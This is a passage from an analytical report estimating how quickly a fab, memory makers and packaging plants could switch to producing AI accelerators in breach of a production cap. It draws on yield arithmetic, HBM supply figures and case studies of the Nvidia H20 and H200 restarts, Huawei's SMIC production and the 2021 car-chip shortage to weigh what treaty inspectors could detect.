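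The following month Rapidus, which had not yet begun commercial production, postponed production of some chips to the year ending March 2029 or later, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. Rapidus attributed the delay to customers' rising technical demands and still planned to make other chips a year earlier.

For now, an assessor shouldn't use the 15- or 50-day targets for any fab that could make accelerators. TSMC's fabs were built around different machines, and replacing those would require a long refit. But if Rapidus reaches 50 days at its planned rate of 25,000 starts a month, the wafer stage of a breakout there would take less than half as long as in a conventional fab. Inspectors would have less time to find unfinished wafers, and there would be fewer to find, because the line would hold about 42,000 instead of 100,000. A measured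 cycle time would be worth requesting as soon as the fab has paying customers.

### Wafers held part-way

The 160,000 phone wafers in the line can't become accelerators. The first masks fix where each transistor goes, and the fab etches that pattern into the silicon and adds material to it. Every later layer has to line up with the ones below, so an accelerator's wiring printed over a phone processor's transistors would connect to the wrong places or to nothing.

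This is true even of a wafer with only a few patterned layers. The fab could polish it back to bare silicon and start again, but that would save only the price of a blank wafer. Only the wafers in the line that haven't received their first pattern could still become accelerators, and they have almost the whole cycle time ahead of them.

A fab could finish part-processed wafers of the right design sooner than new ones. Some chipmakers stop processing wafers before the last wiring layers, store them in a "wafer bank", and add the final layers once they know which product customers want. Pericom Semiconductor, a maker of small, simple chips, reported in 2013 that it could finish wafers from its bank in as little as five weeks, according to EmbeddedRelated. Pericom designed its products so that one kind of part-processed wafer could become several different chips.

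A party with a legal quota of accelerators could also start more accelerator wafers than the quota needed and hold the extra ones near the end of the line. If the extra wafers had 20 of their 80 layers left, finishing them would take 20 to 30 days at 1 to 1.5 days per layer, or about 12 days as hot lots at 0.6 days per layer. Like Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a stock of unfinished wafers would let the party do most of the work before the breach.

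The bank would stay within the quota only if the agreement counted chips at final test rather than when their wafers entered the fab.

Inspectors could use Little's law to detect a wafer bank. A fab that declares 40,000 starts a month and a cycle time of four months should contain about 160,000 wafers. A count of 200,000 would mean either that the true cycle time is five months or that the fab is holding about 40,000 wafers. Inspectors could tell these apart by checking whether the same carriers had stayed in storage for weeks. The method would miss a small bank, because the number of wafers in a real line varies by several per cent. Inspectors would also have to check storage outside the fab, where a bank could be kept.

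A party without a quota would have more trouble. It might try to design a permitted chip with the same lower layers as an accelerator, so that only the upper wiring determined which chip the fab made. But the permitted chip would then contain all the accelerator's transistors, making it as large and expensive as the accelerator. The masks for its lower layers would also be identical, so a rule that classified chips by their transistor masks would count it as an accelerator. Stocks of finished dies shorten the wait even more, but they are better discussed with the timing of packaging.

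### How many of the first chips work

The first wafers of a new product usually contain fewer working dies than later ones. Engineers look for the causes, change the recipes or masks, and check whether the next wafers are better. Futurum's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* says that foundries used to reach commercial yield 3 to 6 months after tapeout on mature nodes, and that it now takes about a year on advanced ones. Futurum, which advises technology companies, gives no source for either figure. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that it takes about 24 weeks to perfect a chip's fabrication and raise its yield and volume.

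Long cycle times are one reason this takes so long. If a change takes 120 days to show up in finished wafers, engineers get only three attempts a year. They can learn faster by measuring wafers partway through production and by sending test wafers through as hot lots. If each hot lot takes 50 days, they get seven attempts a year.

Introducing a new process is much harder than introducing a new product on a process that already works. TSMC moved N2 to volume production in late 2025, and TSMC (2026) reported that N2 accounted for 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. That low share also reflects the cycle time and the gradual installation of machines. A fab that has made phone processors on N3 for years has already found most of the faults that affect every chip on the node. The remaining faults are specific to the accelerator, such as a wiring pattern that prints badly or, as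 with Blackwell, a flaw in the design.

Higher defect densities reduce the yield of large accelerator dies the most. The table uses the earlier formula, Y = exp(−A × D), for dies of 1 and 8 square centimetres. The defect densities are assumptions, since foundries rarely publish theirs. The last column divides a wafer price of 20,000 dollars by the number of defect-free accelerator dies.

| Defects per cm² | Perfect phone dies | Perfect accelerator dies | Accelerator dies per wafer | Wafer cost per die |
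|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 29 | about $700 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% | 6 | about $3,400 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | about 1 | about $17,000 |

At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a company would probably delay the launch, because its silicon would cost five times as much as at 0.1. A government breaking a cap might go ahead, since leading accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars each and it could afford even 3,400 dollars per die. It could also salvage many of the imperfect dies, as Nvidia does.

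Poor yield mainly reduces the throughput r, and the fab can discard the bad dies before they use up any memory or packaging. A fab that devotes all its 40,000 monthly wafer starts to accelerators would make 240,000 perfect dies a month even at 6 per wafer, so waiting a year for a better yield would make no sense.

Low yield matters more in a covert switch. A party that could hide only 500 wafers a month would get about 14,500 perfect dies at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, but about 3,000 at 0.3. At the higher defect density, it would have to hide the work for nearly five times as long to make the same number of accelerators, or use more wafers and run a greater risk of being noticed.

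## Timing the memory, packaging and testing

A finished accelerator die can't run anything until a packaging plant has joined it to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A fab that rushed could probably produce its first accelerator dies in about seven weeks, but new HBM normally takes about six months. Unless the party already had HBM, its first dies would have to wait in storage.

Several plants can make the parts at the same time, and the parts meet in the package:

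```
masks -> logic wafers -> tested dies ------------+

|
DRAM wafers -> thinning -> stacking -> HBM ------+--> packaging --> test --> boards

|
interposers and substrates ----------------------+

time to first accelerator = slowest of the three lines + packaging + test + boards
```

Speeding up the logic fab therefore saves no time if the memory arrives last. Mounting the finished accelerators on boards and building servers is ordinary electronics assembly, and probably adds only a week or two for the first units.

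### How memory makers build a stack

The DRAM dies in an HBM stack sit on a base die, which passes data between them and the accelerator. The newest standard, HBM4, allows up to 16 layers of DRAM, according to Blocks and Files' *High-bandwidth memory v4 supply takes shape* (2026). Making an HBM wafer differs from making an ordinary DRAM wafer in only a few steps, but those steps are slow and delicate. *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (Hsu, 2025), written for the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, lists them.

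Between building the transistors and adding the wiring, the memory maker etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry signals and power from one die to the next. The maker adds the wiring and a layer of tiny solder bumps, fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier, and grinds away the back until the copper shows. A standard wafer is 775 micrometres thick, but a memory die in a 16-layer HBM4 stack is 20 to 25 micrometres thick. The maker then puts bumps on the back, removes the carrier, stacks the dies, surrounds them with resin and tests the stack.

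Samsung and Micron have mostly heated and pressed each die onto the stack in turn. SK Hynix melts the solder in the whole stack at once, which is faster. With either method, one bad joint can ruin a stack. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) uses a simple model in which the yield is the success rate of one joint raised to the power of the number of joints. At 99% per joint, about 92% of stacks with 8 memory dies would work, and about 89% of those with 12.

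The best public figure for the whole process comes from TrendForce's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* (March 2024), which put it at more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging. That is 1.5 to 2 months longer than for DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs, so most of the time must go on work that both kinds need. "Final packaging" presumably means sealing the stack. If it instead means joining the stack to an accelerator, the memory would be ready a month or two sooner.

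Nobody seems to have published a newer figure, but recent plans fit this one. Samsung and SK Hynix were aiming to start volume shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, according to a press report of 26 October 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*). That is five to eight months after the report, and both companies already know how to make HBM4.

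A party in a hurry could give HBM wafers priority, as a logic fab does with hot lots. If priority shortened the work by the same proportion as for logic wafers (from 120 days to 50), six months would become about two and a half, which is still longer than the first logic wafers would take. This is an extrapolation, since memory makers don't publish hot-lot times.

Two other delays reported in the trade press matter less in a breakout. Customers take about two quarters to verify a new HBM product, according to I-Connect007's *Manufacturers Anticipate Completion of NVIDIA's HBM3e Verification by 1Q24*, and TrendForce (2024) reported that makers needed at least two quarters to reach stable yields on HBM3 and the first HBM3E. Newer products may be quicker, since Micron says it is raising HBM4 output about twice as fast as it did with 12-layer HBM3E (S&P Global, 2026). A government breaking a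 cap could skip most of the verification and throw away the bad stacks. The accelerators could then be unreliable, though. Patel, Xie and Bennett describe HBM as the leading cause of GPU failures even in approved products.

### Moving DRAM lines to HBM

A DRAM maker can't turn its half-finished DDR5 wafers into HBM, because the dies lack vias and have the wrong connections. It has to start new wafers. It also needs extra etching, deposition and plating tools to make the vias, extra grinders and carrier bonders to thin the wafers, and more capacity to put bumps on both sides. Stacking the dies then requires precise bonding machines.

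Patel and colleagues identify the via tools as the main bottleneck. Delivery and testing of these tools took 9 to 12 months in 2023, according to TrendForce's *Suppliers Amp Up Production, HBM Bit Supply Projected to Soar by 105%* (2023). An ordinary DRAM line without them would therefore need roughly a year and a half to produce its first stack, with up to 12 months for the tools and then the six months of production.

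HBM also needs far more silicon. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) give a "3-to-1 trade ratio" with DDR5, meaning that a wafer of HBM holds only a third as much usable memory. Chiam and colleagues also estimate about three to one and expect nearly four to one with HBM4. A rough calculation shows where the ratio comes from. SK Hynix's DDR4 packs 85% more memory into each square millimetre than its HBM3, partly because the vias take up space. TrendForce's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024) put HBM yields at 50–60%. If ordinary DRAM yields are about 85% (an assumption):

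```
silicon per working bit, HBM / ordinary DRAM = 1.85 x (0.85 / 0.55) = about 2.9
```

TrendForce's March 2024 figures, with HBM dies 35–45% larger and yields 20–30% lower, imply a lower ratio of about two. The higher estimates are newer and probably a better guide to current products.

The three-to-one ratio limits how much a party would gain by taking memory from phones and PCs. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free ordinary DRAM equal to nearly 80% of the HBM demand for 2026. If the capacity used to make that DRAM were switched to HBM, it would meet only about a quarter of that demand.

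Memory makers have moved a lot of capacity to HBM for commercial reasons. Lee (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand* that HBM output would rise from 170,000 wafers a month to 250,000 by the end of 2026. An increase of almost half in a year is fast, but the makers had been ordering tools for years. TrendForce had expected capacity of about 250,000 by the end of 2024, so either its figure included capacity the makers didn't fully use, or the expansion was late.

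By July 2026 some capacity was moving the other way. DDR5 profits had nearly caught up with HBM profits, and Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly putting their flexible DRAM capacity into DDR5 while keeping the HBM volumes they had promised to customers (Wang 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*). So a line with the extra tools can apparently switch back and forth as prices change.

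A cap would leave a lot of HBM capacity without customers. The owners would presumably use those lines for DDR5 and keep the via tools. A government that later broke the cap would then have to wait about six months for production, but not for new tools. Requiring the owners to remove the via tools could add most of a year to the wait.

Samsung is also reallocating packaging space. Its Cheonan plant is phasing out packaging of Exynos phone processors and reusing the equipment for HBM, according to Tsai's *Samsung's Cheonan plant reallocates packaging capacity from Exynos to HBM* (2026). At nearby Onyang, a contractor is moving out Samsung's DDR5 assembly and test equipment in two phases, starting in November 2026 and the second quarter of 2027, according to TechRadar's *Samsung could follow Micron by outsourcing DDR5 and SSD production* (2026). Clearing the floor will thus take at least five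 months at a commercial pace. Building a new HBM plant on the same campus will take several years.

### How much memory would one fab need?

Suppose a fab with 40,000 wafer starts a month switches entirely to accelerators with two large dies each. At the yields used for hot lots, it would make about 650,000 accelerators a month. If each one carries 288 GB of HBM, as Nvidia's Rubin does, that output would require about 1.5 billion gigabits of HBM a month.

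A single converted fab would use a little over half of the world's HBM. Lee quotes a forecast that Samsung would ship 11.2 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026, with a market share of about 35%, which implies a world total of 32 billion. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply about 35 billion, or 2.9 billion a month.

In a large breakout, the memory supply is therefore likely to limit the throughput r long before the logic fab does. A party with access to 10% of current HBM output could equip about 125,000 such accelerators a month, no matter how many dies it had.

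The party may not control any HBM plants. Most of the world's supply comes from South Korea, whose government could stop exports to a country that broke the agreement. Samsung is unusual because it runs an advanced logic foundry, makes HBM and does its own packaging.

### Packaging and testing

More than 1,000 wires connect an HBM3E memory stack to the logic die beside it. Ordinary circuit boards can't fit wires closely enough for this, so the package needs a base with finer wiring. In CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), this base is an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that contains wiring and vias but usually no transistors. The website The Machine Behind AI gives the order of the work, and the times below are estimates unless a source is cited.

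1. TSMC makes the interposers on wafers of their own, using older lithography machines. They have far fewer layers than a processor, so two to four weeks seems plausible. The work can take place while the logic wafers are in the fab.
2. Machines place the tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer and solder them down. The packaging plant fills the gaps with resin, thins the interposer and cuts out each unit.
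3. The plant mounts each unit on a substrate, a small multilayer board that connects it to the server, and adds a lid.
4. Test machines run the finished accelerator, often hot and for long periods, to find weak parts.

TSMC doesn't seem to have published a cycle time for CoWoS. *Understanding Lead Times*, a guide from the US electronic components trade association ECIA, gives the nearest figure, which is that final assembly and test add 4 to 8 weeks for chips in general. An accelerator has more parts to join and more to test, so the upper end seems more likely at a normal pace. A party that put the first units ahead of all other work and kept testing short might need less than four weeks.

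Packaging was the main bottleneck for accelerators in 2023 and 2024, but Chiam and colleagues think wafers now limit production more. TSMC plans its CoWoS packaging capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have for accelerators, since packaging lines without dies would waste money.

Phone processors don't use CoWoS, so switching a fab from them to accelerators today would free no CoWoS capacity, and little is spare. Only about 16 to 20 interposers for two-die accelerators fit on a wafer, and a logic wafer yields enough good dies for about 16 accelerators. Each extra logic wafer therefore needs almost one extra interposer wafer, and the fab in the example would need up to 40,000 a month. Under a cap, however, the packaging lines that serve today's accelerators might be idle, and their owners could restart them.

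Building new lines takes longer. TrendForce (2025) reported that TSMC sometimes has to bring advanced packaging to peak capacity within three quarters. It does this by ordering equipment while the product is still in development, so a party that ordered only after the breach would probably take longer.

Other companies can do the work too. ASE and its subsidiary SPIL, both Taiwanese, and the US company Amkor have taken on CoWoS work from TSMC. According to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS*, TSMC also plans to buy packaging and testing from Amkor's future plant in Peoria, Arizona, near TSMC's Phoenix fabs.

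Intel's EMIB technique replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges inside the substrate. Amazon is adopting it for Trainium and Google for its TPU, to different degrees, according to Chiam and colleagues. A party couldn't send a chip designed for CoWoS straight to an EMIB line, because engineers would first have to redesign the package, and perhaps the connections on the die, which would probably take months. Substitutes therefore help most if the party has arranged them beforehand.

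### What a party could store

A party can make or buy most of the parts before it breaks the agreement. The time savings in the last two rows are estimates.

| Stored part | Time it saves | Could another accelerator use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tested logic dies | Seven weeks to four months | No |
| HBM stacks | About six months | Yes, if it uses the same generation of HBM |
| Interposers | Two to four weeks | No |
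| Substrates | Several weeks, or more in a shortage | Rarely |

Stored parts have to match the chip they will be packaged with. HBM4 has twice as many data connections as HBM3E, so a stock of HBM3E can't be used with a logic die designed for HBM4. Interposers and substrates are also specific to one product, and a large stock of them would be hard to explain. HBM is the most useful part to store because it takes the longest to make and fits more than one design.

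Huawei provides an example of such a stock. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that the company had received more than 2.9 million accelerator dies made by TSMC, despite US export controls. They also estimated that China had bought 13 million stacks of HBM, including 7 million that Samsung supplied in the month between the announcement of new US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Each Huawei Ascend 910C uses two dies and about eight stacks, so there were enough dies for 1.45 million of these accelerators and enough memory for 1.6 million.

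At ordinary speeds, a company starting both the dies and the HBM from blank wafers would wait about 26 weeks for the HBM and another 4 to 8 for packaging and testing, or 30 to 34 weeks in all. Huawei already had dies and HBM in storage, so it needed only the 4 to 8 weeks for packaging and testing.

Using its own models, SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and that China would use up its stock of foreign HBM by the end of that year, leaving Huawei with logic dies but no memory to go with them. It also forecast that CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, would produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. According to a separate report by the Washington think tank CSIS, cited by TrendForce, Huawei thought it had enough HBM for a year of production, which is broadly consistent with SemiAnalysis's forecast.

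An inspector would have trouble finding a hidden stock of HBM. A stack is less than a millimetre high and covers roughly 1.1 square centimetres, so all 13 million would take up about one cubic metre without their trays. Inspectors would have to count the stacks at the plants that make them.

Memory can also come from finished products. Notebookcheck reported that Huawei was getting HBM by desoldering it from products packaged loosely for that purpose. A party could in principle strip its older accelerators the same way, but it would give up working chips to make new ones and damage some of the stacks.

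### Are memory and packaging the best places to watch?

Packaging plants and HBM producers are both few enough to monitor, as Koopmanschap and Barten argue, but HBM is more promising. Its three makers sell nearly all of it for accelerators and similar data-centre chips. If an agreement allowed a million accelerators a year with eight stacks each, the makers would have little reason to produce much more than 8 million good stacks.

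Inspectors could also notice extra HBM production early. If the party has to make its memory from scratch, it must start the DRAM wafers about six months before the first stacks are ready, and the tools that make the vias would be unusually busy from the first weeks.

The count would need to include scrap, because a maker that achieved a yield of 55% but declared 50% could hide about one good stack in eleven. Base dies offer a partial check, since each stack uses one. TSMC makes them for SK Hynix's HBM4, so inspectors could compare its deliveries with SK Hynix's output. Samsung and Micron make their own for HBM4, so inspectors would have no outside supplier's records to compare.

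Governments could use the same concentration to slow a breakout. In April 2025 Hanmi, a Korean company that made nearly all of SK Hynix's HBM bonding machines, withdrew its service engineers during a commercial dispute. Patel and colleagues thought that SK Hynix would have had to stop shipping its main products within months, or even weeks, if the engineers had stayed away. A similar withdrawal might stop production of new HBM within the warning time, but it would not affect stacks already in storage.

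Inspectors can recognise an accelerator most easily at the packaging plant, but even if they noticed on the first day, they would have only the 4 to 8 weeks of packaging and testing left, plus whatever time the party needed to produce enough accelerators. The number of sites could also grow. Besides ASE, Amkor and Intel, the Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building capacity for vias and stacking, and plants that packaged permitted chips can take on HBM, as at Cheonan.

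The most serious gap is that an accelerator doesn't have to use HBM. A party could surround its logic die with GDDR, the memory in graphics cards, and use a simpler package. Such a chip would be much slower at work that depends on reading memory quickly. A top graphics card with GDDR7 reads about 1.8 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for a Blackwell accelerator. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues consider both GDDR and LPDDR (the memory in phones) unsuitable for training leading language models with modern methods or running them at large scale.

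That judgement applies to companies that need competitive chips, but a government without HBM might accept worse ones. It would avoid the six-month wait for memory, although it would need more accelerators to do the same work, which raises N in the breakout formula. Cerebras, a US company, already sells wafer-sized accelerators that keep their fast memory on the logic silicon and use no HBM. Inspectors who watched only HBM and CoWoS plants would miss both kinds of chip, so they would still need to check the masks and wafers in the logic fab.

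## Checking the estimate against switches that have happened

The times estimated so far for wafers, memory and packaging can be added up and compared with real changes of product. For a company that already has its masks, they give:

```
Ordinary pace, new HBM:      26 weeks HBM + 4-8 weeks packaging, test      = 30-34 weeks
Ordinary pace, stored HBM:   13-17 weeks wafers + 4-8 weeks                = 17-25 weeks
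Hot lots, stored HBM:        7 weeks wafers + about 4 weeks                = about 11 weeks
Stored dies and HBM:         4-8 weeks packaging, test                     = 4-8 weeks
```

Four recent cases help check the estimate. Two are restarts of Nvidia accelerator production at TSMC, one is a Chinese foundry that makes both phone processors and accelerators, and one is the rush to make car chips in 2021. None of them was a breakout, and the companies involved have published only part of what happened.

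### The H20 and a nine-month restart

TSMC was making the H20, Nvidia's cut-down accelerator for China, until the US government blocked its export in April 2025. Nvidia had to void its customers' orders and cancel the capacity it had booked at TSMC, which then moved the lines to other customers' chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's China restart faces production obstacles, The Information reports*. Reuters was relaying a story from the technology site The Information and could not immediately verify it.

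In July the US government said it would allow sales again. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Beijing that restarting the supply chain would take nine months, or about 39 weeks.

Nvidia already had the design and the masks, and TSMC had been making the same die since 2022. The nine months therefore had to cover only manufacturing and waiting. How they divide depends mainly on where the memory would have come from:

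| Source of the HBM | Manufacturing at an ordinary pace | Left for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| New stacks | 30–34 weeks | 5–9 weeks |
| Stacks already made | 17–25 weeks | 14–22 weeks |

So manufacturing could account for anything from just under half of the nine months to almost nine-tenths. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025) reports that Nvidia had moved the H20 to a newer kind of HBM earlier that year and that SK Hynix was reportedly considering making more of that memory, which suggests that Nvidia would have needed new stacks. But it also reports that TSMC's 4-nanometre lines were so full that even the most urgent lots were hard to prioritise, so a wait of several months for a place in the fab is also plausible.

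Some of the delay was also Nvidia's choice. It could presumably have restarted sooner by diverting some wafers from its Blackwell accelerators, which are made with the same family of processes. It had little reason to, because Blackwell was a better product with plenty of buyers.

No one observed the full nine months. In late July, Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Nvidia already had 600,000 to 700,000 in stock and had sold about a million in 2024. TrendForce's survey found no sign that suppliers were seeing higher demand. The Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia halted production towards the end of August, according to The Hans India's *Nvidia Restarts H200 AI Chip Production for China After US Clearance*. There seems to be no public figure for how many of the 300,000 TSMC made.

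The nine-month figure is therefore one executive's estimate, which he gave while asking customers for orders. A long lead time encourages customers to commit early, so he may have rounded up. Even so, his estimate is only slightly longer than the 30 to 34 weeks calculated for a restart with new memory.

### 250,000 H200s in a few months

The H200 restart appears much faster. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell this more powerful accelerator in China. By then, Nvidia had largely wound down production of its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). The most detailed account of what followed is *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

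| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Nvidia has about 700,000 H200s in stock |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that he will allow sales to China. Nvidia probably orders more production |
| 6 January 2026 | Reuters reports that Nvidia is increasing H200 production |
| 5 March | The Financial Times reports that Nvidia has stopped, after making about 250,000 |
| 17 March | Huang says that Nvidia is restarting production |

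Suppose Nvidia had started new wafers on 1 December, before most of the public events in the table. At 90 days, which is fast for ordinary lots, the first wafers would have left the fab on 1 March and then needed at least four more weeks of packaging and testing, so none of the accelerators would have been ready when production stopped. If every wafer had been a hot lot, the first accelerators would have been ready in mid-February, leaving a little over two weeks to finish all 250,000.

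Almost all of them must therefore have come from wafers that TSMC had started earlier, unless the press reports also counted unfinished chips. Huang said in January that H200s were already "flowing through the line", which fits with wafers having been partly processed when the policy changed. Nvidia may also have had finished dies in storage. Its H20 stock included unpackaged chips in July 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Won’t Restart China H20 AI Chip Production, Says Report*, and the H20 and H200 use the same die. But Nvidia hasn't said how many dies or partly processed wafers it had in December, or whether any dies intended for H20s went into H200s.

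Each H200 carries six stacks of HBM, so 250,000 of them needed 1.5 million stacks. A memory maker would also have had to start those stacks by about August 2025 for Nvidia to have finished accelerators in early March. The H200 uses the same stacks as the B200, one of the Blackwell accelerators, and IFP points out that Nvidia could move stacks from one product to the other without its suppliers changing anything. There is no public record of whether it did.

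Packaging might have been the hardest part to speed up, because TSMC's own lines were full. Nvidia used Amkor for the chips bound for China, which would have avoided some of the wait at TSMC, but Amkor's capacity isn't public.

The number of wafers was probably never a problem. If each wafer gave about 32 working dies, as in the earlier calculations, 250,000 accelerators needed about 7,700 wafers. A fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month starts that many in six days. The two restarts differed because Nvidia's suppliers had done different amounts of the work in advance.

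Nvidia had also reserved more than half of TSMC's CoWoS output for 2026, according to IFP, which says that large customers reserve production years ahead but choose the product much later. Nvidia could therefore schedule H200 production without waiting for another company to give up capacity. Under a cap, a company could likewise use capacity it had reserved for permitted chips to make accelerators.

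The halt in March shows how quickly a company can change its plans. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia had moved capacity at TSMC from the H200 to its newer Vera Rubin products. Less than two weeks later, Huang told reporters the company was restarting H200 production, according to Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026). The H200 and Rubin use different nodes, and TSMC could hardly have converted machines from one to the other and back in 12 days. More likely, Nvidia changed what it planned to start next, or which products would get packaging and parts. The reports don't identify which kind of capacity moved.

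TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026) cites an estimate from the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn that Nvidia could reallocate or expand H200 capacity within about three months. This is close to the 11 weeks for hot lots with stored memory, but the comparison may be misleading because Wallstreetcn gave no breakdown, and the three months may be the time until new wafers start rather than until new accelerators are ready.

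Later deliveries don't settle the question, because import approvals had held them up and Nvidia could have filled the orders from stock. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that limited numbers had reached ByteDance and Tencent, so deliveries began about five months after the restart. A week later, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

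### Huawei's phone processors and accelerators

SMIC, China's leading foundry, is the closest real case to a fab switching from permitted chips to capped accelerators. It makes two kinds of chip that Huawei designs, the Kirin processors for its phones and the Ascend accelerators, in the same fab and on the same 7-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei, China's only real hope for homegrown AI hardware in volume*.

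SMIC worked up to large accelerator dies through easier products. Its first 7-nanometre chips were for mining cryptocurrency, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023). Mining chips are simpler than phone processors because they don't need dense SRAM. SMIC was selling them by July 2022, and the Kirin processor in Huawei's Mate 60 phone followed in August 2023. It also makes sense to find a process's faults on a phone processor before attempting an accelerator, since the Kirin die covers about 107 square millimetres and the Ascend 910B about 665. A fab that makes only permitted chips therefore still gains experience it could use for accelerators.

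*Exclusive-AI chip demand forces Huawei to slow smartphone production* (Potkin and Zhu, Reuters, February 2024) reported that Huawei was giving Ascend AI chips priority over Kirin phone chips at the facility they shared, and had slowed production of the Mate 60. Its sources said that low yield was limiting output and that Huawei hoped the arrangement would be temporary, but they didn't say when it had begun. Buyers were already complaining of month-long waits for the phone.

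Later evidence complicates this account, because most of the early Ascend dies came from the stock that Patel and colleagues traced to TSMC. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites SemiAnalysis for a later start at SMIC, with production increasing from the third quarter of 2024, at least five months after the Reuters story.

Both accounts could be right if SMIC was already making Ascends in early 2024 but getting very few good ones. The table applies the earlier yield formula to the two dies, with assumed defect densities:

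| Defects per cm² | Good Kirins per wafer | Good Ascend dies per wafer | Kirins given up per good Ascend die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 540 | about 41 | 13 |
| 0.3 | about 430 | about 11 | 40 |

At the higher defect density, making 10,000 good Ascend dies would leave Huawei with about 400,000 fewer phone processors. A small and disappointing run of accelerators could therefore have caused a phone shortage that customers noticed. Phone buyers were also waiting because the Mate 60 was popular, so the shortage alone doesn't show how many wafers were switched from phone processors to accelerators.

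The clearest information on timing comes from JP Morgan analysts, who estimate, according to 3DTested, that SMIC takes about six months to process an Ascend wafer and two more for packaging and assembly. The article gives 90 to 100 days for a 7-nanometre wafer at TSMC and 30 to 60 days for CoWoS packaging, or four to five months in total. If both companies use about 80 masks, TSMC takes about 1.2 days per layer and SMIC about 2.3.

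Eight months is an outside estimate, not a measurement, but a recent product roughly fits it. The Ascend 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that studies trends in AI. At eight months, wafers started in that quarter would become finished accelerators between September and November. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported that Huawei expected full-scale shipments in the second half of the year.

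SMIC takes longer than TSMC to make chips, so an assessor who applied TSMC's cycle time to SMIC's fab would expect the first accelerators three or four months too early. The reason for the difference isn't public. SMIC may have too few of the better lithography machines, or its fab may be less efficient.

Ascend output has grown since 2024. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 units in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from 300,000 a year earlier, according to Báo Mới's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin* (2026). Huawei did this without cutting back on phones. It sold nearly 47 million of them in 2025, and it says it has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since 2023, according to *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

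We can't tell from these totals how many wafers SMIC moved from phones to accelerators, because many of the Ascends contained TSMC dies and SMIC was adding capacity at the same time. Estimates of that capacity also conflict. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC alone to reach 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Nikkei's sources put the figure for all of China below 20,000 in early 2026, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

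Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that SMIC was giving Ascend chips a fairly small share of its capacity because phone processors made better business sense, and that this could change quickly. They didn't say how many weeks it would take. They also noted that Huawei could make fewer phone processors without leaving China short of phones, since Oppo and Xiaomi get their processors from TSMC. Under a cap, a government would find it easier to take over a domestic fab if the country's phone makers could get processors from abroad in this way.

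By 2026 memory was limiting Huawei more than wafers were, and the company partly worked around this limit. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to phone memory (LPDDR) instead of HBM. The chip reads its memory at half the speed of the older 910C, so Huawei designed it for processing the user's prompt, the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. Epoch AI expects this chip to account for half of Huawei's 2026 output, so substitutes for HBM can support large-scale production.

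### Car chips in 2021

The 2021 car-chip shortage is the only one of these cases in which governments pressed a foundry to change what it made. Carmakers had cut their orders early in the pandemic, and when they tried to restore them late in 2020, other customers had already taken the capacity. In January 2021 Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart asking for help, and the United States and Japan made similar requests. On 28 January TSMC said it was reallocating wafer capacity to car chips and hurrying them through its fabs.

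Output rose within about three months. TSMC's revenue from car chips was about 30% higher in the first quarter of 2021 than in the previous quarter. Some of that increase must have come from wafers TSMC had started before the governments stepped in, because carmakers had begun ordering again in late 2020.

Catching up with demand took longer. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told *60 Minutes* in May that the company had started squeezing in extra car chips in January. He expected to meet customers' minimum needs by the end of June, five to six months after it started. He said the shortage of cars would last longer because a car chip takes seven to eight months to pass through the whole supply chain.

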